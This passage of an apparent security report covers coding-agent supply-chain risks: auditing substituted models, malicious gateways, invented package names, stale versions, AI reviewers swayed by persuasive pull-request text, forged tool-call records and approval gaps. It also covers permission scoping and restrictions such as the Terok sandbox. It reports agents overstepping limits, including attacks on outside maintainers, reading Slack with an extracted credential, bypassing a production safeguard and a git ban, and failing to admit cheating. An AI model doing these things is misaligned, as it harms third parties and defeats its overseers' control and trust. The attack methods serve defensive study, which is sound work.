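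API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. In simulated audits where 10% of 200 requests were diverted to a substitute model, it detected the diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test format. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. However, when the substitute for a Qwen model was its previous release, served from the developer's platform, and the replies were long, API-TAIL detected the diversion only 7% of the time, even with a quarter of 400 requests diverted.

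API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, so it cannot audit GPT or Claude models. Comparing right and wrong answers works without the weights but can miss the substitution even when many questions are diverted to another model. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, their test detected the diversion only 4% of the time when OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the questions meant for Astra.

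### Proofs for a random sample of requests

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose that providers prove which model they ran. Proving every reply would take far too long, so an auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof only after receiving the replies:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's full-precision weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them.
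2. For every reply, the provider records the scores from which it chose each token and sends the customer a commitment to them.
3. When the auditor asks for proof, the provider reruns the request with the committed weights, making the model follow the tokens of the original reply.
4. The provider proves how far the new scores are from the recorded ones, again without revealing the weights.

The rerun has to follow the original tokens, so a rounding difference cannot lead it to produce different text. For Llama 3 70B, the gap between the scores exceeded a chosen threshold for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% when the provider secretly used a lower precision, and 11% when a much smaller model generated the output.

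Lower precision is hard to prove from a single reply. In the least favourable experiment, the audit detected it in 1.3% of affected replies. Guo and colleagues use 1% to calculate how many requests an auditor needs. If the provider lowers precision on a tenth of its requests, each audited request has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing this, so an auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of catching the provider.

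A smaller substitute model is much easier to catch. The audit detected it in at least 42% of affected replies, so about 70 requests would be enough.

Recording the scores reduced the provider's capacity by at most 1%, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original reply. The prototype produced its proofs inside an enclave on an Intel processor, so it still relied on a chip maker's security, although the abstract describes a method without trusted hardware. Purely mathematical proofs would avoid this reliance but require much more computation.

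Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats to save money and does so on at least 10% of requests. Audits from other accounts would not detect an attacker who diverted only one customer's requests.

### The right model behind a dishonest gateway

A service can pass all these audits and still deliver harmful code. The genuine model may contain a backdoor, which even an honest provider would serve. A gateway can also alter the genuine model's reply on its way back, as attackers who controlled LiteLLM could have done. Encryption does not prevent this, because the gateway decrypts the customer's request and opens a separate connection to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the agent cannot tell the provider's original reply from a substitute.

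An attacker who alters a model's reply to a coding agent can do harm by changing just one package name in an installation command. The rest of the reply is genuine, so a fingerprint test could still identify the right model.

Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 gateways in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026). According to the blog post *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), they bought access to 28 on sites such as Taobao and found the other 400, which were free, in public communities. Nine gateways, eight of them free, inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen accessed decoy cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in their requests, and one used a planted key to take cryptocurrency. Fu, Li and colleagues report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) that two of the 428 adapted their behaviour to avoid detection. Most of the 428 were free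 services of unknown origin, so the figures don't show how often established gateways cheat.

Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 replies from their own sample. But their requests were harmless and separate, and a gateway might insert malicious content only during a long session or after receiving real credentials. Four services returned tool calls that the request had explicitly disabled, although none did so in the second round. Five reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. A customer cannot tell whether the extra tokens come from hidden instructions or false accounting.

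Fu and colleagues used 400 malicious examples to test how four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) handle altered replies. Some alterations only added a tool call, while others also rewrote the explanation to match it. Without extra safeguards, none of the agents resisted any type of alteration. The harness had no way to check that a reply came from the provider. Restricting the agent to approved commands and having another model review the replies reduced the danger but did not remove it.

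If providers signed their replies, a harness could reject any that a gateway had altered. A gateway could also run its forwarding program in an attested enclave, so that customers could check the program before sending anything. Both solutions depend on companies the customer doesn't control. A team whose agent can run commands can avoid the gateway's part of the risk by connecting directly to the provider.

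## Checking package choices, code reviews and approvals

Even a genuine model reached through a trustworthy gateway can name a package that does not exist or overlook a flaw in the code it reviews. The first mistake is easier to catch because a program can check the registry to see whether a package exists, when it first appeared and which version is newest. No registry lists the flaws in a new pull request, so a clean report may mean either that the code has no flaws or that the model missed them.

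### Packages that do not exist

A model generates package names by choosing likely tokens, so it can suggest a package that doesn't exist. This is called package hallucination, and it is usually harmless because the package manager can't find the name and stops with an error. But an attacker can ask popular models many programming questions, collect the nonexistent package names they suggest, and upload malicious packages under those names to npm or PyPI, where anyone with an email address can publish. When a model later suggests one of those names, installing the package runs the attacker's code. This attack, called slopsquatting, requires no contact with the victim and no tampering with the model.

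*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) reports the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. Sixteen models from 2023 and 2024 wrote 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weights model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented name. These rates are about a fifth lower than those in earlier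 versions of the paper. The largest correction was to stop counting correct import statements as invented names when a package's module has a different name from the package.

None of the five models is among the newest flagships, and the test covered single answers, not agents that can search a registry before choosing a package. The rates are therefore a poor estimate for a current coding agent, but they show that two years of progress had not removed the problem from models that answer without searching.

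Attackers have so far made little use of package names invented by models. Of 2,282 names that were unregistered when a model invented them, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the other packages, and researchers also reserve such names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

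Checking that a package exists does little against this attack. It stops names that would have caused an error anyway, but lets through any name that an attacker has already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a developer's own machine, found that half of the package names these models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. A better check also covers the package's age, its publisher, how many projects use it and whether its name is one letter away from a popular one. A program can look up all of this, but somebody still has to decide how new or obscure a package can be before it needs a person's approval.

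### Versions from memory

A model can also name an old version of a real package, because its training data does not cover later releases. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) measured how often this happens and built a program of the same name to prevent it. They call a dependency stale if its declaration does not resolve to the latest stable release.

YUL runs as a hook, a program that the harness starts at a fixed point in its loop whether or not the model calls it. When the agent tries to write a manifest, the file that lists a project's dependencies, YUL reads the proposed text before it is saved and looks up each package in its registry. It blocks the write if a package does not exist, if its version is older than the latest release, or if the permitted range excludes that release. The model receives a message with the correct version and tries again, and YUL checks the new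 attempt. It also checks versions named in installation commands.

The test used 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems. Each task asked for a feature that one of the ecosystem's most downloaded packages could provide, without mentioning a dependency. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times without YUL and three times with it, for a total of 720 runs. The researchers left out runs in which the agent never declared the expected package.

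| Ecosystem | Opus, stale without YUL | DeepSeek, stale without YUL | Opus, corrected by YUL | DeepSeek, corrected by YUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | none stale | none stale |
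| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 | none stale | none stale |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

GitHub Actions accounts for most of the stale runs. Without it, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. No package manager command adds an action to a workflow file, so both agents typed version tags from memory, such as v4 of an action that had reached v7. In most of the other ecosystems, they usually ran a command that automatically fetches the newest version. The agents differed on Maven because Opus looked up versions on Maven's central server in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in 14.

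YUL failed in five runs. Two Opus runs declared the dependency in a part of the Cargo manifest that YUL could not read, and one kept an older release for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek rejected YUL's message as false. It did not recognize the versions that YUL recommended, and in 11 runs it treated the message as a possible prompt injection, though it usually complied after checking. Opus did not, apparently because Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat hook messages like messages from the user. OpenCode returned the same text as an error from the writing tool, without identifying its source. DeepSeek's caution was reasonable, since many real attacks also appear as unexplained instructions in a tool's output.

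YUL's rule counts a run as corrected when it ends on the latest release, which does not show that the program still works or that the old version was vulnerable. For one project that had to run on Java 7, both agents deliberately chose an older release of the Kotlin language in most runs, and the rule counts that choice as a mistake.

### When the newest release is the dangerous one

YUL's rule treats the latest release as the safest. It would have rejected version 2.2.3 of the Cline CLI and recommended the altered, unauthorized version 2.3.0 while that was the latest release.

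The opposite rule is a cooldown, which makes projects wait before adopting a new release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) traces the idea to the updater Renovate, which added a cooldown in 2019. Renovate did so because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Dependabot, pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm and uv added cooldowns in 2025 and 2026 to protect against malicious releases.

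Sharma and colleagues object that cooldowns lengthen the time a project spends on old code. They cite a 2015 study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. That is a correlation, and teams that neglect updates may neglect other precautions too. A cooldown also usually lasts days, whereas the median dependency is 278 days behind its latest major version, according to an industry report that Sharma and colleagues cite. Findings about months of neglect are therefore of little use for judging a cooldown of a week.

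A registry check can easily combine the two rules by requiring the newest release that is at least a few days old, with an exception when a newer one fixes a known vulnerability. The exception should depend on a public vulnerability database, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. Agents would then stop using two-year-old versions without being the first to install a release uploaded that day.

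When YUL corrects a GitHub Action, it also replaces the version tag with a full commit hash, the kind of pin that withstood the attack on tj-actions/changed-files. For other packages, YUL accepts an open-ended version range, so the code can change after review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration of this by the company SafeDep, in which a skill's script named a dependency without a version. At the time of review, the package was harmless or did not exist yet. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and unless a lockfile prevented it, the next run would install that version without any change to the skill's own files.

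### Reviews that follow the description

A code reviewer should reach the same verdict on the same code, no matter how the author describes it. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models do this, using 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 fixed files. They asked each model whether each file was vulnerable, first with a neutral prompt and then with prompts that hinted at or asserted an answer. The last column of the table gives the results when the prompt asserted that the file did not contain the type of flaw being checked for.

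| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral prompt | Fixed files flagged, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files flagged when told there was no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% |

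The high rates for the neutral prompt are less impressive than they look, because the models flagged almost as many of the fixed files. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged the same share of both. When the researchers checked 240 of the alarms on fixed files by hand, a quarter pointed to other real bugs, and for Opus 4.5 more than half did. Still, a team that measured only how many known flaws a reviewer catches would have given nearly all of these models an excellent score.

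An outsider who opens a pull request controls its description, commit message and code comments, but not the project's review prompt. The researchers therefore prepared pull requests that undid the fixes for 33 vulnerabilities in 20 real projects. They submitted these to private copies of each project's AI reviewer, which was either Claude Code or the commercial service CodeRabbit. When the descriptions were bland, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33. Three of the four that passed did so because of a bug in CodeRabbit.

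Simply claiming that an expert had written the code, or that it was correct, made no lasting difference to CodeRabbit and sometimes made Claude Code more suspicious. The researchers then had a language model write a detailed technical case for each change, submit it, and revise it after each rejection, up to ten times. This got 28 of the 29 rejected changes approved, at under $2 per attempt. These descriptions relied only on false arguments about the code, whereas GitInject's review test planted a file of instructions to the reviewer. In one case, the reviewer accepted a bogus mathematical proof that the flaw was impossible and rated the change's security 10 out of 10.

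The approvals were fairly stable. Claude Code approved the same pull request again in 76% of repeat reviews, and CodeRabbit did so in 66%. The researchers did not test the descriptions on people, but they expect people would find them odd.

When the description, commit message and comments were hidden from the reviewer, it again rejected all 28 changes. This makes hiding them an attractive defence, although an honest description helps a reviewer understand a change. The test also favoured the defence, because the attacker had refined the text against a reviewer that could read it. An attacker who knew that the reviewer saw only code would work on disguising the code instead.

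Other context can change a verdict too. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code in either reassuring or alarming context. The average gap between the two versions was 33.2% when they changed the wording of the task, 23.5% when they changed the verdict of an earlier check, and 18.4% when they changed the code's supposed author.

Alarming context led models to flag more code as vulnerable, but it raised false alarms about as much as correct ones. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without finding the actual flaw. Shahriar and colleagues also forged commit details and an earlier scan report in a simulated pipeline, which made a model miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected. Telling the models to ignore everything except the code did not stop the attack.

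### Reviews that never happened

A forged record of tool calls can make an agent skip a code review. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* demonstrates this on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In each case, a user had asked the agent to review a pull request and merge it if it was sound. The attacker puts the forged record in the pull request's description, which the agent reads before the code. The record imitates the step that fetches the code and shows a harmless change as the result.

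Forged data does not have to be an exact imitation to work on a language model, because the model relies on resemblance. An ordinary program that reads structured data would treat the forged part as plain text because it lacks the right punctuation. In tests on six models, forged entries in a common data format worked 31% to 43% of the time. The best defences against planted instructions let through at most 0.7% of instruction attacks but up to 50% of the forged data.

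Part of this problem can be settled by checking records instead of relying on judgement. The model may be wrong about which tools it has called, but the harness runs those tools and keeps its own log. The harness could block a merge unless the log shows that the agent fetched the current version of the change. This would confirm that the agent had received the code, but not that it had understood it.

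### What a person approves

All three agents asked for permission before merging, but the researchers still count the attack as a success. Each request included the agent's reasoning, which relied on the forged record and made the merge look safe. The researchers argue that users would probably approve, but did not test this with users. Anyone who opened the pull request would have seen the real change, but people generally use a reviewing agent to avoid rereading everything themselves.

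Even after a careful review, an approved file or command may do something the reviewer didn't approve, because it often depends on other files. Suppose a maintainer approves a workflow file that deploys a service using Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from a folder of configuration files. If somebody edits one of those files after the approval, the deployment can change even though the workflow file is still identical and passes a hash check.

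Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, defines a run's authority set A as the files the run is configured to read. An approval records the hashes of a set of files S. It is sound when S contains all of A, and exact when S = A. Changes to files in A that are missing from S get past the approval, while extra files in S force people to approve again after edits that make no difference.

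In the history of 20 public repositories, 542 commits changed a file in the authority set, and 296 of them (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. These were ordinary edits by honest developers. One repository contributed 130 of the 296, and without it the share is 43.6%, so the figure depends on the sample. Hossen also shows how an attacker could exploit this gap. On a local copy of one project, changing one line in a settings file lowered the number of people who must approve a high-risk change from one to zero without changing the approved policy file.

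Approving a whole commit and running exactly that commit closes the gap between what was approved and what runs. This doesn't suit standing permissions, such as a rule that lets an agent run the deployment command for weeks, because any later commit would invalidate them. Recording the authority set works better for these permissions, and would have required a new approval after about one commit in ten.

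Somebody then has to list the files, and agents do this unreliably. Hossen asked Claude Code and Codex to produce such records for four tasks. The records covered every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs, but two by Claude Code for a Terraform deployment included none of the deployment's 42 Terraform files. Both of these records looked correct and had a valid hash. For the same deployment, 16 runs produced five different lists. Hossen recommends taking the list from a source that a program can verify, such as Terraform's record of its inputs, and treating the agent's list only as a proposal.

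An approval prompt can also show the wrong information. Hossen cites security companies' reports of coding agents whose prompts showed a path inside the project while a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) redirected the write elsewhere. He also cites a flaw in Cursor, fixed in 2025, where an approved MCP server's settings could change without a new prompt.

### How carefully people read prompts

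The evidence on whether people read approval prompts is mostly indirect. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most commands an agent proposes are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone is not evidence of carelessness. However, it does indicate that the rare bad request arrives among many good ones, and people tend to stop reading prompts in those conditions.

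Research on other software gives reason to expect this. In a 2012 study, Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participating Android users paid attention to an app's permission requests when installing it. Programmers know more about commands than phone users know about permissions, but they see far more prompts in a day. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

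A team can measure how carefully people check approval prompts by occasionally inserting a harmless request that nobody should approve, such as a command that writes to the wrong folder, and counting how many people refuse it. An assessor should not count approval prompts as a strong barrier until the team has measured this. People would probably pay more attention to fewer prompts about more serious actions than to a prompt for every command.

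### Second opinions and shared mistakes

Teams often respond to an unreliable check by adding another. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 10% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of flaws. If the second check instead misses 60% of the flaws that got past the first, both miss 6%, so adding the second check prevents less than half of the first check's failures.

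Programmers or models that work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers wrote the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Language models have more in common than those programmers did, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 605 names, so any of the other four models would have repeated about one in six of its mistakes. *Names Can Hurt* reports that when one model failed a request, another model of the same family succeeded only 16.5% of the time. The paper recommends pairing models from different families, which is sensible, but such models can also share mistakes, since the five models in Churilov's study came from four companies.

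A second AI reviewer is also less useful if it reads the first one's verdict. Shahriar and colleagues found that earlier results influence later ones. The second reviewer should see only the code and give its verdict before anyone compares the two verdicts. Even then, an attacker who can run copies of both reviewers can keep revising a pull request until both accept it.

Tests run the code, so no description of it can change their results. However, they cover only the cases their author thought of, and when one agent writes both the code and its tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Tests written earlier by somebody else are better evidence. The pull requests by Alexopoulos and colleagues undid security fixes. A project that had added a test with each fix could have caught them, unless they also removed the tests. A simple program can detect removed tests and send the change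 to a person.

Static analysis, which searches code for dangerous patterns without running it, is also unaffected by persuasion. Only one attack on CodeRabbit still failed after ten revisions. It reintroduced a call to a function that executes text as code, and CodeRabbit flagged that call every time, whatever the description said. But the decision has to use the static analysis result without an AI component reinterpreting it. In another case, CodeRabbit searched the code for a protective function, found its name in a comment the attacker had planted, and withdrew its objection.

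Static analysis also has gaps where AI reviewers are weakest. Shahriar and colleagues found that context had 1.3 to 2 times as much effect on flaws that require reasoning as on flaws with a recognisable pattern. Pattern-based tools also tend to miss the flaws that require reasoning, such as a missing check on whether a user may see a record. Adding static analysis to an AI reviewer therefore protects well against dangerous function calls, but much less against mistakes in a program's logic. Human reviewers' time is best spent on changes to login and access rules.

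### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

An AI reviewer usually gives reasons with its verdict, and a maintainer may take them as a sign that the verdict is sound. But the reasons may describe the code incorrectly, and even if they are accurate, they may not be what led to the verdict.

Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the first possibility by comparing the models' explanations with the actual fixes. When the models correctly called a file vulnerable after a neutral prompt, Opus 4.5 cited something other than the known flaw in 46% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 71%. Scoring only the verdicts would count all of these as successes. The maintainer can detect this kind of error by checking the explanation against the code, but that repeats part of the review.

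The second possibility is harder to check because a model generates its explanation the same way as the rest of its output, so the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the verdict. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may leave out less, but readers can't tell whether a plausible explanation is complete just by reading it.

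Repeated runs with one thing changed are better evidence of what caused a decision. In the YUL experiment, DeepSeek saw that the newest release of a MySQL database package was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, and chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". An assessor could test this choice by repeating the run several times with the same release numbered 9.8.0 instead of 26.7.0. If DeepSeek accepted it, the unfamiliar number would be the likely cause of its original choice. If it still chose 9.7.0, the assessor would have to look for another cause.

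## Limiting what a component can reach

An assessor who has tested an AI component, checked its files and questioned its supplier may still be unable to rule out a backdoor, a substituted model or an injection nobody has tried yet. It is easier to find out what a compromised component could do, because that depends mostly on accounts, files and network settings, which people can inspect, and very little on the model.

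A component's permission scope is everything it could read, change, send or start with the access it has, whether or not its task requires it. The scope includes indirect effects, so if a component can change a file that a release job later runs, its scope includes whatever that job can do.

### Tracing the scope

Suppose the maintainers of the date library use an agent to review pull requests. The agent's commands run under a user account and can normally read whatever that account can, which on a laptop may include SSH keys and other projects. The files the agent can write matter just as much, especially files that other programs run or that hold the agent's own settings. Rehberger's attack on GitHub Copilot worked because the agent could edit the file that defined its permissions.

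A component may be able to get credentials from environment variables, files on disk, or a cloud service that issues them on request. The assessor should check with the issuer what each credential permits, since its name may be misleading. Cline's credentials for nightly releases, for example, could also publish ordinary releases. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take there.

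The assessor needs to know which servers the agent can contact and where it can publish text. An agent that comments on public issues can send information to anybody, even if it can't open a network connection itself. The assessor should also find out whether the agent can push to the main branch or start a release, and whether its approval counts towards the approvals required for a merge.

The last step is to follow the agent's output. Merged code goes into the next release, a cached file may go into another job's build, and on GitHub even labeling an issue can start a workflow. For each job that uses the output, the assessor adds whatever a malicious output could make that job do, then follows that job's output in the same way. For the date library, the trace ends at every application that installs it.

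A simple script can replace the model in much of this testing. It runs with the agent's account and tokens and tries to read files, contact servers and change a test repository. If the script reaches a server once, the agent can reach that server too, so the test doesn't need to be repeated. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a different method might work.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

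Some permissions are much more dangerous together than separately. Simon Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent may collect the private data and send it out. Willison's example from software development is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues and private repositories and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

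Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C includes making changes as well as Willison's outward communication, so the rule also covers attacks that don't steal anything.

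This difference matters for a review agent that has no network access but can approve a merge. Suppose it reads untrusted pull requests on a public repository and holds no secrets. It has no private data and no way to send any out, so it correctly passes the trifecta as a test for data theft. But an attacker who wants to get a backdoor into the date library only needs the agent's approval.

Under the Rule of Two, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. It clearly has A and C. It also has B, because a branch that feeds public releases is a sensitive system, so the right to merge into it counts as both B and C. An assessor who thinks of B only as private data would find just A and C, and the diagram that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes labels every combination of two properties "Safe". Meta considers A with C safe because a hijacked agent that can't reach anything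 sensitive, such as one in a test environment, does no meaningful damage, but this agent can reach a release branch.

The agent's lack of network access doesn't help much either. Once the agent has approved the attacker's code, that code may run in the release job, which has a network connection and may be able to publish. Meta applies its rule to each session separately, so an assessor can miss this route. In the Cline chain, the triage agent and the release workflow were also separate jobs, connected by a shared cache. The assessor should apply the rule to the whole permission scope, including later jobs.

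An agent that recommends a merge and leaves the decision to a person would satisfy the rule. A hostile instruction could still cause the agent to overlook a flaw, and the person might trust its verdict. Meta acknowledges this kind of failure and gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

### Harm without an attacker

Meta also describes a design with B and C but not A, in which an internal coding agent can change production systems but reads only material from trusted authors. This protects against prompt injection, but Meta notes that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. In 2026, several agents caused or attempted serious harm without any hostile input.

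In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which it tests how well models can hack. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, which Willison found surprising, and OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst result, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted a malicious code change, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to mislead other people's coding assistants with a prompt injection.

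The researchers then replayed the situation with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model continued the attack in every sample, although it usually answered correctly when they asked it separately whether the attack would harm somebody. When they also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

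Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in its own tests in July. Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Anadolu Agency's report of the disclosure says that a malicious package Mythos 5 had uploaded to PyPI ran on 15 systems.

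AISI then measured how often models do this. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in which a model faces a hard hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and the internet happens to be available. Other models simulated all the tools, so no attack could reach a real system. The researchers also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to try to block hacking.

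GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures include attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked, although press reports describe them as completed attacks. The figures could also be too low, because some runs ended before the model got past a simulated sign-up page.

Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to act against outside targets. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke this behaviour, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports figures from OpenAI's system card, apparently from an earlier version of the test. According to these figures, the behaviour appeared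 in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited its use.

Asking for permission was a poor safeguard. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked in 82% of runs and always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as permission. An unattended harness should therefore refuse such requests or pause the agent until a person replies.

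Astra often detected signs that its surroundings were simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the attacks. That explanation offers limited reassurance, because Mythos 5 also described the real maintainer it was attacking as simulated.

OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks is closer to normal use than hacking exercises without safeguards. Gooding reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, or about one task in 1,600, and 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard. A company that gives such an agent 10,000 tasks a month would expect about six serious cases a month, if its tasks resemble OpenAI's.

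An agent may not tell the team when it has taken forbidden or out-of-scope actions. AISI tested models for cheating, meaning the use of such actions to complete a task. It found that every model attempted to cheat at least sometimes, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. Access restrictions work the same way whether the cause of such actions is an attacker, a backdoor or an agent that goes too far in pursuing its task.

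### What each restriction stops and what it costs

| Restriction | Failure it stops | What can still go wrong | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Use of a stolen token days later | Misuse while the token is valid | Long unattended tasks, unless something renews the token |
| A new, isolated runner for each job | Malware that survives into later jobs or reads other projects' secrets | Theft of anything the job itself holds | Sharing caches, and tests that need internal databases or special hardware |
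| Network allowlist | Sending secrets to an unknown server or fetching malware from one | Leaks through a permitted site | Reading documentation and installing packages from new sources |
| Separate publishing job | Theft of the publishing credential from the agent's job | Publication of malicious code that somebody has merged | Letting the agent repair and repeat a failed release |
| Fixed rules in the harness | A forbidden action, whatever the model decides | Harm through permitted actions | Legitimate exceptions that nobody foresaw |

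Short-lived tokens would have helped Cline, because the unauthorized release used a token that its staff had meant to revoke eight days earlier. GitHub's repository token, for example, expires when the job ends. But malware can use a token within seconds of finding it, so short-lived tokens also need narrow permissions.

An allowlist is only as strict as its most permissive entry. A coding agent often needs GitHub, and access to GitHub usually includes access to strangers' repositories and public comment pages. A gateway that permits only certain operations on one repository is much stricter, but someone has to maintain it. The allowlist also has to cover directory lookups, since the setup script in the 0DIN demonstration received its final command through one.

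Separating the publishing job from the agent's job works only if the publishing job uses nothing the agent's job leaves behind. It should start from the reviewed commit on a clean machine, download its dependencies again, and check them against the hashes in the lockfile.

Fixed rules that only filter the wording of commands are weak. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that got round a ban on the git command by using Git's programming interface from a Python script. Removing the shell would be a stronger rule, but then the agent couldn't run tests. It is often better to enforce the rule where the action takes effect. For example, the repository's server can refuse every merge that no person has approved, whichever command the agent uses.

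Few studies have measured how much these restrictions hinder an agent's work. GitInject's trial of defences covered only five review tasks, so it is a poor guide to how much the restrictions would hinder an agent that writes and tests code all day.

### Terok as a worked design

Vyskočil and colleagues, at a German research centre, want agents to run without step-by-step approval. They argue that approving every command removes most of the benefit of an agent and that most developers eventually choose "allow all" anyway. Vendors are moving the same way. Willison notes that Anthropic has made Claude Code's automatic approval mode the default on three of its plans. Terok, the researchers' open-source environment, lets the agent act freely inside an enclosed space and controls what enters and leaves.

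The design treats the model, any instructions it picks up and the code it writes as untrusted. It has four safeguards:

1. Each task runs in its own container, which keeps the agent's programs away from the developer's files. Terok uses Podman, a program for running containers, without administrator rights.
2. A firewall outside the container blocks outgoing connections by default. The developer can permit a destination for one task, and the firewall keeps a log.
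3. A local copy of the repository takes the place of the one on GitHub or GitLab. The agent can commit and merge there freely, and the developer decides which changes to forward to the real repository.
4. A vault outside the container holds the credentials. When the agent contacts a service, a proxy inserts the real key on the way out.

An agent needs a key to reach its own model, but a hijacked agent could leak that key. Terok's vault addresses this by keeping the key out of the container.

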